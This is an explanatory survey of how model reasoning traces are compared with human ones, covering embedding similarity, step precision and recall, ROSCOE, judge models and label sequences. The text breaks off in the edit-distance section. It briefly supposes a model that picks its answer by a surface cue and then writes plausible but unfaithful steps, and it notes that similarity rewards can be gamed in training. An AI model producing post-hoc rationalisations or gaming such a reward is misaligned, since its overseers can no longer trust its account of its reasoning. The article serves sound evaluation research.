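# Comparing AI reasoning traces with human ones: measures of meaning and structure, and how they can be gamed

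## What is compared: human traces, model traces and their steps

A reasoning trace is the sequence of written or spoken steps that a person or a computer model gives on the way to an answer. A pupil produces one by showing the working for a sum, as does a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) when it writes out intermediate steps along with its answer. Researchers call the model's written steps a chain of thought. To compare a model's trace with a human one, they use a person's trace for the same question as the reference trace, then measure how similar the two are in meaning (semantic similarity) and in organisation (structural similarity).

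Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that an accuracy figure does little to show what a model did on any particular question, though grading the answer alone would take less work. A model may have met a near-copy of the question in training, or the wording of the options may give the answer away, and with four options a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), cites a benchmark on which faulty traces with correct answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level mathematics.

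That is a reason to read traces, but it doesn't explain why they should be compared with human ones. Arithmetic often needs no human standard, since a program can check each line. But no program can check whether a glance in a video showed embarrassment, so Mathur, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SOCIAL GENOME*, collected human explanations of social scenes as a standard for models that take video as input. In other work, the model is supposed to resemble a person. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compares model-written remarks with those of real learners because the model's task is to imitate a novice. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, have a scientific motive. They note that models solve hard problems and then fail on simpler variants, and think this suggests that models reach their answers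 differently from people.

### A running example

The following example is invented, though its first step resembles an illustration from Mathur and colleagues. A person and a model each watch a short video and answer the question "Why did the woman react?" Both conclude that something surprised her, and each gives three steps.

| Step | Text | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| h1 (human) | She steps back with her mouth open | visual |
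| h2 (human) | Her voice rises when she says "what?" | vocal |
| h3 (human) | People react this way to unexpected news | outside knowledge |
| m1 (model) | The woman moves backward | visual |
| m2 (model) | She is standing in a kitchen | visual |
| m3 (model) | Stepping back often signals surprise | outside knowledge |

The label "vocal" covers how a voice sounds, "verbal" covers what people say, and "outside knowledge" covers what the viewer knew before watching the video.

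### Likeness, correctness and faithfulness

A model's trace may resemble the human one, be correct, or be faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A trace with one of these properties may lack either of the others.

A model's step can be correct without resembling anything in the human trace. Step m2 is an example, since the woman may well be standing in a kitchen. A model trace can also resemble a human one and be wrong, because people make mistakes. In a large study of people solving number puzzles aloud, described below, roughly half the attempts ended without a solution, so a model trace that closely resembled one of those would resemble a failure. Nwadike and colleagues define a valid trace without reference to human ones, as a trace in which each step is right by the rules of its subject and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion.

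Faithfulness is harder to judge from outside. Suppose the model in the example had picked its answer because the right option was the longest of the four, and had then written m1 and m3 to fit it. Both steps would be sensible and resemble the human's, but neither would have influenced the choice. Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes too. If it doesn't, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

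Comparing a trace with a human text cannot replace such a test. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judges can only measure plausibility, because if the judges already knew how the model worked, nobody would need the explanation. They extend the objection to answer keys that people provide, since these reflect human ideas of what the model should have done. Their example is a text generator trained on human explanations, which learns to produce convincing accounts of another component's decisions with no guarantee that the accounts are true. The same objection applies to human reference traces. The argument also implies that a faithful trace can score badly, because if a model reaches its answers in an unhuman way, a faithful account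 of its computation would not resemble a person's.

Direct tests of faithfulness rest on differing assumptions, and their conclusions vary across tasks and models, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The term "faithfulness" also has no settled meaning. Lee and Hockenmaier found that papers most often use it for a text's logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to correctness.

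### Where human traces come from

The human traces in Social Genome, Mathur and colleagues' dataset, are explanations that people wrote after the fact. The dataset has 272 one-minute videos of people interacting, 1,486 multiple-choice questions about them and a human trace for each question, with 5,777 steps in all. Annotators hired through the recruitment website Prolific each watched two videos and filled in a spreadsheet, one step per row, starting with small observations and building up to interpretations. Each step in the finished data has one tag for the channel of its evidence (visual, verbal, vocal or none) and another for whether it uses outside knowledge, so a visual step can also depend on outside knowledge. The running example simplifies this to one tag per step. Visual cues appear in 44% of the steps, verbal cues in 27% and vocal cues in 17%, while 51% draw on outside knowledge.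 Two of the researchers checked every trace, corrected small errors such as wrong tags and sent unsatisfactory work back.

The annotators saw the correct answer, highlighted in yellow, before they wrote anything, though the instructions asked for "the reasoning steps you took to reach the correct answer". Mathur and colleagues had piloted the task with and without the answer shown, and report that showing it did not change the traces' detail, structure or coherence. This is weaker evidence that the traces record how anyone would have worked the answer out, and they are best taken as justifications of a known conclusion. The models were not shown the answer. They had to choose an option and explain the choice, so a model that chose wrongly was arguing for a different conclusion from the one in the reference trace.

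The references are also short, averaging 3.89 steps and 43 words, although the instructions asked both annotators and models for five to ten steps. Each question has only one reference trace, so model traces are compared with a single viewer's account, and another viewer might have noticed something else, such as the woman's hands.

Speech recorded while people solve a problem comes closer to the process. In a think-aloud study, people say whatever comes to mind as they work, and researchers analyse the transcript. Psychologists used the method to study chess, physics and insight puzzles in the early years of cognitive science, usually with one or a few participants because coding transcripts by hand took much time and training. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the coding and recruited 700 people to play the Game of 24, in which the player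 combines four numbers between 1 and 13 by basic arithmetic to make 24. They instructed 640 people to speak their thoughts and gave the other 60, a control group, no such instruction. Each person had ten problems and up to three minutes for each. Every 20 seconds, software prompted participants to say more if they had gone too quiet.

A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a search graph. Each point in the graph is a set of numbers still available, and most arrows are operations the player tried. The language model agreed with two human coders less than they agreed with each other, but it coded the whole collection in under two hours for $74, while a person would have needed about 816 hours. The researchers discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 trials because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the task, and kept 4,947 after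 further exclusions.

Talking aloud may change how people think, which is an old concern about the method. On the problems that both groups attempted, the speakers solved 49% and the control group 53%, a difference just short of statistical significance. The speakers also took about seven seconds longer (125.1 against 117.7 seconds). Much the same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that speaking slows people down without changing their approach very much, though which problems people solve is only indirect evidence of how they solve them. Speakers also leave some thoughts unsaid, and the coding loses some of what they do say, since the graphs had no place for a remark like "There has to be some multiplication here".

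Think-aloud collections can supply many reference traces for one question. Li and colleagues gathered 1,346 spoken traces on 30 problems, about 45 per problem, and 450 model traces on the same problems. Having so many human traces per problem makes it possible to test whether a model differs from people more than people differ from each other.

Polished solutions are the third source. A teacher, a textbook or the author of a test sets out the right way to do a problem, and the writer, who already knows the route, leaves out the search. Lee and Hockenmaier give one for the Game of 24:

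5 + 7 = 12, then 12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24.

A player thinking aloud might have tried and dropped several other combinations first. Polished solutions are easy to check, and a step in a model's trace can count as progress if it occurs in the solution. But problems often have more than one good route. The same four numbers also make 24 as (5 + 7) × (6 − 4), and a model that went this way would share only its first step with the published solution. The choice of reference also affects what a low score means, because false starts that would look natural beside a think-aloud transcript count as surplus beside a polished solution.

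### Cutting a trace into steps

Most of the measures work step by step, so someone has to divide each trace into steps. In the running example, each sentence is a step. Social Genome's annotators divided the human traces themselves, row by row. Mathur and colleagues split the models' output at line breaks, numbering or sentence ends, depending on the text, and removed lines that only repeated the question or the answer choices. Human and model steps in the same comparison therefore came from different procedures.

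*TRACES* (2026), a paper about stopping a model's reasoning early to reduce costs, reports no consensus on what a step is. Some researchers split traces by sentence and some by paragraph, while others prompt the model to write special markers between its thoughts or have a model do the splitting. The usual rule is to start a new step at every blank line. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) supports this rule as a practical default because paragraph breaks often fall where the solver turns to a new subgoal, but acknowledges that few studies have tested it. Where a model puts blank lines also depends on the formatting of its training examples, so two models may divide the same argument into steps of quite different sizes.

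The alternative is to cut traces by meaning. *StepWiser* (2025) has a language model start a new chunk whenever the purpose shifts, so that each chunk serves one purpose, such as setting up an equation. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) objects that the cuts differ from one run to the next and that the model may alter the text while dividing it. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) offers partial evidence of how much simpler rules lose. In its trial on 545 traces from one model, a program cut the text at transition words such as "now". Of the program's pieces, 91.5% matched a language model's segmentation and 8.4% needed further division. No human checked either segmentation, and each new model needed its own list of transition words.

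How a trace is divided into steps matters because the scores are averaged over those steps. Step h1 reports both the movement and the open mouth. If an annotator had put these in separate rows, the human trace would have four steps, and m1, which mentions only the movement, would match one of the two new steps well and the other hardly at all. The model's score would change even though the text of both traces stayed the same. Merging m1 with m2 would hide the irrelevant mention of the kitchen in an otherwise relevant step.

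These effects need not overturn a large result. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared traces that the same model wrote in different languages. Many pairs that looked very similar as whole texts ranked lower when matched step by step. When the researchers kept only pairs with equal numbers of steps, the share of pairs with this mismatch fell by only 1.0 to 2.9 percentage points in the three evaluations of one model. Li and colleagues avoid dividing traces into steps by marking stretches of text that show a given mental operation, such as checking a result, and letting the stretches overlap.

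### Turning steps into numbers

"Steps back" and "moves backward" have little wording in common, so counting shared words would miss the connection between h1 and m1. Researchers instead convert each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows, **a** and **b**:

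$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The result is not a percentage of shared meaning, and different embedding models give different values for the same pair of sentences.

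For the running example the similarities, invented like the steps themselves, are these:

| | h1: steps back, mouth open | h2: voice rises | h3: reaction to unexpected news |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1: moves backward | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| m2: in a kitchen | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| m3: stepping back signals surprise | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Step m1 closely matches h1, and m3 closely matches h3. The model's step about the kitchen has no close match in the human trace, and no step in the model's trace closely matches h2, which is about the woman's rising voice.

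Precision and recall, two measures from search engine research, can measure these shortcomings separately. In search, precision is the share of returned results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant items that were returned. Step precision is the average similarity between each model step and the closest human step, so the model's step about the kitchen lowers it. Step recall is the average similarity between each human step and the closest model step, so it falls when the model's trace has no step about the voice.

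Scores like these can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. If the reward is similarity to a human trace, training favours whatever raises the similarity, whether or not the reasoning improves. For this reason, Sun and colleagues advise against using their own scores as a training target.

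## Measuring whether two traces say the same things

### Counting shared words

The crudest way to compare two traces is to count the words they share, as the ROUGE family of scores does. Researchers first used these scores to grade automatic summaries. ROUGE-1 counts single words that occur in both texts, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the count by the length of the model's text gives precision, and dividing by the length of the human text gives recall.

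These counts score paraphrases too low. In the running example, the human trace has 21 words and the model's has 15, and the only words they share are "she" and "back". ROUGE-1 precision is 2/15, or 0.13, and recall is 2/21, or 0.10. ROUGE-2 is zero. The counts also rank the model's individual steps wrongly. Step m1, "The woman moves backward", shares no words with any human step, while the irrelevant step about the kitchen shares "she" with two of them. Steps that differ in meaning can also share most of their words. "She steps back with her mouth closed" has six of its seven words in common with h1.

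### One embedding for a whole trace

Embeddings reduce the dependence on wording. The simplest way to use them is to give each trace a single embedding and take the cosine between the two. Mathur and colleagues combine the embeddings of a trace's steps into one aggregate, **M** for the model and **H** for the human, and compute

$$S_{\text{trace}}=\cos(\mathbf{M},\mathbf{H})$$

The result is one number for the pair of traces. It gives no hint of where the traces differ, and it blends good matches with bad ones. Suppose that the aggregate is the sum of the step embeddings, each scaled to length 1. The top line of the cosine formula is then the sum of all nine similarities in the example's table, including those between steps that have nothing to do with each other. (The bottom line depends on how similar the steps within each trace are to one another. The table doesn't give those figures,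 so the example has no whole-trace value.)

Because everything goes into one sum, the general subject of a trace can outweigh its details. Sun and colleagues compared a five-step English trace about whether Aristotle could have used a laptop with a Chinese translation and got a whole-trace cosine of 0.851. Leaving one of the intermediate steps out of the translation lowered the cosine only to 0.848, though this is a single trace.

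Long traces also cause a problem when an encoder (the model that computes embeddings) has to read the whole text at once. The encoder that Sun and colleagues use for single steps reads at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and drops the rest, but many of their traces have more than 1,000. For whole traces, they switched to an encoder that reads about 8,000.

### Matching step by step

A finer method compares every model step with every human step. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between model step $i$ and human step $j$, with $n$ steps in the model's trace and $q$ in the human's. In these terms, step precision is

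$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,s_{ij}$$

Mathur and colleagues use this formula under the name Similarity-Step. In the running example, the best matches are 0.80 for m1, 0.30 for m2 and 0.70 for m3, so step precision is 1.80/3 = 0.60. Readers can now see that the kitchen step, m2, lowers the score. But no model step has h2, the remark about the woman's voice, as its closest match, so step precision would still be 0.60 if the human trace had never mentioned the voice.

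Their other step-level measure counts the model steps whose best match exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.6 after trying it on the data:

$$S_{\text{num}}=\#\{\,i:\ \max_{j}\,s_{ij}>0.6\,\}$$

Steps m1 and m3 pass and m2 does not, so the count is 2. The count is easier to read than an average of cosines, but a cosine of 0.61 adds as much to it as 0.95, and 0.59 adds nothing. Its maximum is the number of steps in the model's trace, so a longer trace has more chances to score. Two model steps may also match the same human step, so a count of 2 doesn't guarantee that the model covered two of the human's points.

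The average and the count can rank models in opposite ways. When the models in Mathur and colleagues' study received no worked examples, the open model Video-ChatGPT had the highest step precision of the six that wrote traces (0.45) but the lowest count (0.33 steps per trace). Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had slightly lower precision (0.43) and the highest count (1.04). Video-ChatGPT's steps were evidently moderately similar to something in the human trace but seldom close to it. Trace length probably contributed too, since the models generally wrote more steps than people, and Gemini's traces differed most in length from the human ones.

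A threshold also has to suit the encoder and the purpose. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same encoder as Mathur and colleagues, but to find steps that repeat an earlier step of the same trace. Its threshold is 0.85, because lower values flagged too many steps that were not repetitions. No step in the running example would match at that level. Barrios and Jin (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, used a different encoder and settled on 0.35. They tried four encoders at five thresholds each and found that the choice of encoder changed the scores by four to eight percentage points, and the choice of threshold by two to three. The ranking of the models stayed the same throughout.

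### Recall and F1

Step recall runs the comparison in the other direction:

$$R=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\max_{i}\,s_{ij}$$

The best matches in the example are 0.80 for h1, 0.25 for h2 and 0.70 for h3, so the average is 1.75/3 = 0.58. The kitchen step, m2, has no effect on this score because it isn't the closest match for any human step.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one figure, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

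$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the example this is 0.59. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two values. This matters little here, because the values are nearly equal, but it matters a great deal for an accurate, short trace. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant, one of 20 models that Barrios and Jin tested on questions about images, had a precision of 0.974 and a recall of 0.416. The ordinary average of the two is about 0.70, but the model's F1 was 0.564.

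Barrios and Jin compute precision, recall and F1 by counting matches instead of averaging similarities. They pair steps one to one, taking the most similar pair first and accepting only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.35. Precision is the share of model steps that are paired, and recall is the share of reference steps that are paired. In the running example, m1 pairs with h1 and m3 with h3, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. The step about the kitchen gets no credit, whereas it contributed 0.30 under the averaging formula. *RusFinChain* (2026), a collection of financial problems in Russian, reports both threshold-based and continuous versions.

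Of the 20 models, 19 had a precision well above their recall, which Barrios and Jin describe as cherry-picking. Low recall in this study is largely due to short traces. With one-to-one pairing, a trace's recall equals its precision times the number of model steps divided by the number of reference steps. GPT-5.2 Instant wrote 4.64 steps on average and the references have 11.6, so even perfect precision would have left its recall at around 0.40.

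Whether those short traces left out anything important depends on the references. Four models drafted these, a program merged the drafts, and a fifth model and a human annotator checked the result. One reference takes ten steps to establish that the letter Z is not visible in a photograph of some keys. Barrios and Jin answer that high coverage is achievable, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a recall of 0.765. However, it used 17.1 steps per question, and its precision fell to 0.701. Human references as short as those of Mathur and colleagues would make high recall much easier to reach and high precision harder.

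### ROSCOE: averages and worst cases

Scoring a trace step by step goes back to a suite of 18 measures that Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, introduced because existing scores such as ROUGE compared two texts only as wholes. Its basic quantity is the alignment value, which is the best cosine match for a step, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$a(m_i)=\frac{1+\max_{j}\,s_{ij}}{2}$$

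In the running example, the alignment values are 0.90 for m1, 0.65 for m2 and 0.85 for m3. From the human side, they are 0.90 for h1, 0.625 for h2 and 0.85 for h3. The suite builds several scores from these values, three of which compare a model's trace with a reference trace.

| Score | How it is computed | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alignment | mean over the model's steps | 0.80 |
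| Redundancy | lowest value among the model's steps | 0.65 (m2, the kitchen) |
| Missing step | lowest value among the human steps | 0.625 (h2, the voice) |

Higher is better on all three, so a *low* redundancy score indicates a redundant step. Reasoning alignment rescales step precision, here from 0.60 to (1 + 0.60)/2 = 0.80. This makes weak matches look stronger. Two steps with a cosine of 0 would get 0.5, and the kitchen step's 0.30 becomes 0.65.

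The choice between a mean and a minimum matters more. If the model added seven steps that all aligned at 0.90, the mean would rise from 0.80 to 0.87, and the kitchen step would have little effect on it. If the model instead described the kitchen twice, the mean would fall to 0.76. The minimum would stay at 0.65 in both cases. The mean therefore reflects how much of a trace is off the point, while the minimum reflects only how bad the worst step is. A minimum suits an argument that fails if one link is missing. However, one badly divided step or bad embedding can determine the whole score, and long traces have more steps that could go wrong.

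Most scores in the suite don't need a reference trace, because Golovneva and colleagues did not want to assume that one exists. These scores compare the model's steps with the text of the problem. One of them, the mean alignment between the steps and the problem's sentences, is called "faithfulness", although it measures only whether the trace sticks to the problem. Another score multiplies each step's distance from the problem by its distance from the reference, so a step counts as a hallucination only if it is far from both. The score therefore does not penalize a step for using outside knowledge if the reference uses the same knowledge.

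Scores of this kind are hard to compare across datasets. Golovneva and colleagues planted errors in sound traces and looked for a cut-off score that would separate the damaged traces from the sound ones. They could usually find one within a single dataset. But a cut-off of about 0.95, which worked for detecting repeated steps in a set of science explanations, would have flagged nearly every trace in a set of commonsense questions, including the undamaged ones. A score of 0.80 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of sound traces on the same problems.

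### Matching sentences, then steps

Steps can contain several sentences, and a single embedding for a long step has the same weakness as a single embedding for a whole trace. Sun and colleagues therefore match at two levels, using at both the greedy matching of BERTScore, an earlier measure that compares the embeddings of individual tokens. Greedy matching pairs each item with its closest counterpart in the other text, even if that counterpart is already paired with another item.

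The inner level compares two steps by matching each sentence in one to the closest sentence in the other. Averaging the similarities in each direction gives a precision and a recall, and their F1 is the similarity of the steps. Suppose that h1 consisted of two sentences, "She steps back" and "Her mouth is open", with invented similarities of 0.85 and 0.15 to the only sentence in m1. The average is 0.50 from the human side and 0.85 from the model's side. The F1 is 0.63, a partial match, because m1 doesn't mention her open mouth.

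The outer level repeats the procedure with steps in place of sentences. If $\sigma_{ij}$ is the similarity of step $i$ in one trace and step $j$ in the other, and the traces have $n$ and $q$ steps, the score for the traces is

$$S=F_1\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\sigma_{ij},\ \ \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\sigma_{ij}\right)$$

In the running example every step is one sentence, so the inner level changes nothing and, before any rescaling, $S$ would be the 0.59 already computed. Several steps can match the same counterpart, so if a trace splits one point across two steps, its score drops less than it would under one-to-one pairing.

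Sun and colleagues also adjust the scale. Unrelated sentences rarely have a cosine of exactly 0, and a perfect translation rarely reaches 1. Both limits differ between pairs of languages. For each pair, they estimate a floor, the average cosine between sentences from traces on different questions, and a ceiling, the 90th percentile of the cosine between a sentence and its machine translation. They then convert each raw cosine $c$ to

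$$\tilde{c}=\frac{c-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

and set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The adjustment can be large. On a set of yes-or-no questions the floors ranged from 0.157 to 0.381. With a ceiling of 0.94, a raw cosine of 0.50 would become about 0.44 at the lowest of those floors and about 0.21 at the highest. A comparison of human and model traces in English would need a different ceiling, perhaps from paraphrases, but the floor would work in the same way.

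Calibration mainly gives meaning to the ends of the scale. It barely changes the order of the scores within a language pair, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that 0.6 means the same thing for English and Spanish as for Hindi and Chinese. The general level of the scores also shifted when they changed the encoder, so they rely on rankings within one encoder.

They call $S$ "structural similarity". The name is misleading in the present context, because the formula contains nothing about the position of a step and measures only shared content. (They have a separate score for order.) Their tests with the trace about Aristotle make this plain:

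| Chinese version | Whole-trace cosine | Content score $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| direct translation | 0.851 | 0.827 |
| same steps in reverse order | 0.834 | 0.857 |
| one step left out | 0.848 | 0.746 |
| steps merged into fewer, coarser ones | 0.826 | 0.723 |
| concrete comparisons replaced by general claims | 0.779 | 0.366 |
| unrelated trace | 0.346 | 0.035 |

Reversing the steps did not lower the content score, while omitting a step lowered it noticeably and vagueness lowered it by more than half. Merging steps also lowered the score, which is less desirable because merging changed only how the content was divided.

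Whole-trace and step-by-step rankings also differ widely on ordinary traces. In Sun and colleagues' 18 evaluations, which cover six models and three sets of questions, 52.1% to 67.3% of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-trace cosine were outside the top quarter for step-by-step content. We would expect 75% if the two scores were unrelated, so whole-trace similarity carries some information about matching steps, but not much.

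### Numbers and contradictions

All the embedding scores miss differences in meaning that the encoder fails to capture. An encoder may place two sentences close together when they differ only in one number or the word "not", because their wording and subject are nearly the same. It may also place "Her voice rises" close to "Her voice falls", although they contradict each other.

Golovneva and colleagues tested how serious this can be for arithmetic. They planted errors in the equations of one-step word problems and computed alignment scores between each solution and the text of its problem. They then measured how well those scores separated damaged from undamaged solutions, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. With a general-purpose encoder, the best separation was 0.198. With an encoder trained further on sound and deliberately damaged reasoning, it was 0.879. The damaged training examples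 were of the same general kind as the test errors, so the improvement may be smaller for other kinds of mistakes.

Another remedy is to check the numbers separately. *RusFinChain* compares each step's intermediate result as well as its meaning, and combines the two similarities either by a weighted sum, with 0.85 for meaning and 0.15 for the number, or by multiplying them. If a step has a meaning similarity of 0.90 but an entirely wrong number, the weighted sum is still 0.77, while the product is 0. Multiplication is a form of gating, since a step gets no credit for similar meaning unless its result is also right. This seems better for finance, where describing a calculation correctly is of little use if the result is wrong.

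To catch contradictions in ordinary language, *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026) adds a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The procedure first finds the evidence sentence closest to a reasoning step. If the cosine similarity between them passes a threshold, the step receives 0.5 points, plus an amount that grows with the probability that it follows from the evidence and minus an amount that grows with the probability that it contradicts the evidence. The paper compares steps with evidence rather than with a human trace, but the same correction would work on a pair such as "rises" and "falls". The correction depends on the second model's accuracy and helps only if the cosine has found the right pair.

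### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use a language model to compare the traces. Usually, a model or the person who wrote the reference trace first splits it into single claims. A judge model then reads the AI's trace and decides whether it contains each claim. Finally, a program combines these decisions into a score, usually recall, which is the share of reference claims found in the AI's trace.

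In the running example, a judge might find that m1 partly covers h1, because it mentions the movement but not the open mouth. It might accept m3 as a full match for h3 and find no match for h2. If a partial match counts for half, recall is 1.5/3 = 0.50. Unlike a cosine, the judge can give a reason for each decision, which a person can check.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such procedure in detail. Its human texts explain why one of two chatbot responses is better, rather than how to solve a problem, but the matching works the same way. OpenAI's GPT-5 splits each explanation into separate points, dropping generic remarks and duplicates. A judge model scores every pairing of a human point and a model point from 0 to 1. A program then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total and divides that total by the number of human points. The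 one-to-one rule stops a single broad statement from counting as a match for several human points. This measure of recall doesn't penalize surplus points, so Wang and colleagues also make every model list the same number of points when they compare models.

One of their cases concerns advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred response B and made four points, including that response A went over the limit and left out the product's name. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The judge matched three of o3's reasons to the expert's and none of o3-mini's. In its reasons, o3-mini noted that B *labelled* its advertisements "Under 100 Characters" and that A did not mention the limit. This shares a subject and some words with the expert's point about length, so an embedding comparison might well have matched the two. The judge gave it no credit because o3-mini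 had not checked the advertisements' actual length.

A judge's score depends on which model is the judge and on the instructions it is given. Wang and colleagues had two different models do the matching and got almost identical results (R² = 0.983, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This suggests the choice of judge matters little for their task, though two judges can make the same mistakes. The instructions may matter more. In *MM-THEBench* (2026), which tests models on questions with images, the judge may declare a match only if the model's step has an equivalent meaning, is of the same type (knowledge, perception or reasoning) and is factually correct or logically consistent. The score therefore combines similarity with correctness, and a low one may mean that a step is missing, of another type or wrong.

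Studies in medicine and law use judge models or similar matching mainly to measure recall, because their references are seldom complete. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) takes clinicians' reasons from published case reports and has a judge model look for each one in the trace. It does not compute precision, because a report may leave out sound reasons and a model should not lose credit for supplying them. *MedGuideX* (2026) measures recall of reasons from the same clinicians and reports that its own model covers 62.8% of them, against 50.8% for GPT-5. In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), legal experts define a fixed set of fields for each case, and recall is the share of fields that the model fills correctly. Fixed fields make it mostly clear what counts as one claim, but they suit only subjects in which every argument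 has the same parts.

When a language model has to find the claims first, it can miss some. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a language model extract the legal issues from 35 court judgments and compared the results with two human annotators' lists. Of the issues the model extracted, 94.4% were also on the annotators' lists, but it found only 69.9% of the issues one annotator had marked and 82.3% of the other's. Most of the misses came from a few difficult judgments. The annotators also differed. On the 20 judgments both had read, one marked everything the other did and a good deal more. Missed claims can distort a comparison of traces in either direction. If the extractor misses a claim in the human trace, the evaluated model isn't penalized for leaving it out, but if the extractor misses a claim in the evaluated model's trace, that model appears to have omitted something it wrote.

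## Measuring the kinds of step and their order

Scores for shared content do not depend on the order of the steps. To measure organisation, researchers either label each step by kind and compare the two sequences of labels, or keep the embeddings and check whether matching steps come in the same order.

Labels also remove the effect of wording. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparing two solutions directly as strings of text mostly picks up surface differences and cannot reliably tell a missing step from a harmless change of order.

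### Labels for steps

In Social Genome, each step's tag gives the source of its evidence. The human annotators chose a tag for each step from a drop-down menu, and the models had to tag their own steps. VideoChat2, Video-ChatGPT and LLaVA-Video left most of their traces untagged, so Mathur and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini add the missing tags. In a sample of 48 model traces, human reviewers judged 98% of the tags correct.

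A correct tag identifies the source a step cites, which may not be where the information came from. LongVA, which receives no sound, wrote of a woman's "tone suggesting frustration" after describing her dissatisfied face. It presented this as vocal evidence, so a comparison of tags would match it with a human step about a voice the annotator had heard.

A well-known scheme for mathematics comes from Alan Schoenfeld, who studied hundreds of hours of recordings of students and mathematicians thinking aloud and divided their work into episodes such as planning and checking. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to model traces with a system called ThinkARM, which gives every sentence one of eight labels, Schoenfeld's seven episodes plus Answer. The examples below are invented and use a Game of 24 with the numbers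 4, 5, 6 and 7.

| Label | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | restates the problem | "I have 4, 5, 6 and 7." |
| Analyze | draws an inference without calculating | "If I keep the 4 for last, the others must make 6." |
| Plan | announces the next move | "Next, I'll add 5 and 7." |
| Implement | carries out the move | "5 + 7 = 12." |
| Explore | raises a possibility | "Maybe division would work." |
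| Verify | checks a result | "That uses each number once, so it's right." |
| Monitor | marks a pause or a doubt | "Hmm, wait." |
| Answer | states the solution | "The answer is (5 + 7 − 6) × 4." |

GPT-5 assigned the labels to 410,991 sentences from 15 models' solutions to 100 problems. It received a guidebook and the preceding sentences with their labels, and had to justify each choice. On a test set of more than 7,000 sentences that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs 86.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.83.

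GPT-5's remaining errors tend to favour Implement over Analyze. Of the 1,407 test sentences that people labelled Analyze, GPT-5 labelled 225 Implement, but it made the opposite mistake only 15 times. Overall, it labelled 1,115 sentences Analyze and 2,976 Implement, while people labelled 1,407 and 2,666. A study that relied on GPT-5's labels would therefore overstate how much of a trace is calculation. The two categories are hard to separate even in the guidebook, which puts "Let's denote..." under Analyze in one entry and "Let's denote x=10" under Implement in another.

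Lee and colleagues' system, TACReward, uses 20 finer labels for mathematical activities, such as "Recall Definition", "Apply Theorem" and "Verify With Example". A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, must choose exactly one of these labels for each non-empty line of a solution. Line breaks therefore affect the sequence of labels, since a line that applies a theorem and then simplifies the result gets only one. To test the labeller, Lee and colleagues replaced it with two other models and found that training with the resulting scores worked about equally well. The choice of labeller seems to matter little for training, but similar training results are not evidence that the labels were accurate.

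### Edit distance between label sequences

In the running example, the label sequences are:

- human: visual, vocal, outside knowledge
- model: visual, visual, outside knowledge

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Here it is 1, because replacing the model's second "visual" with "vocal" makes the sequences identical. Dividing the distance by the sequence length, 3, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

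Mathur and colleagues' version, which they call DifferenceSequence, divides by the combined length of the two sequences:

$$DS = 1-\frac{\text{distance}}{n+q}$$

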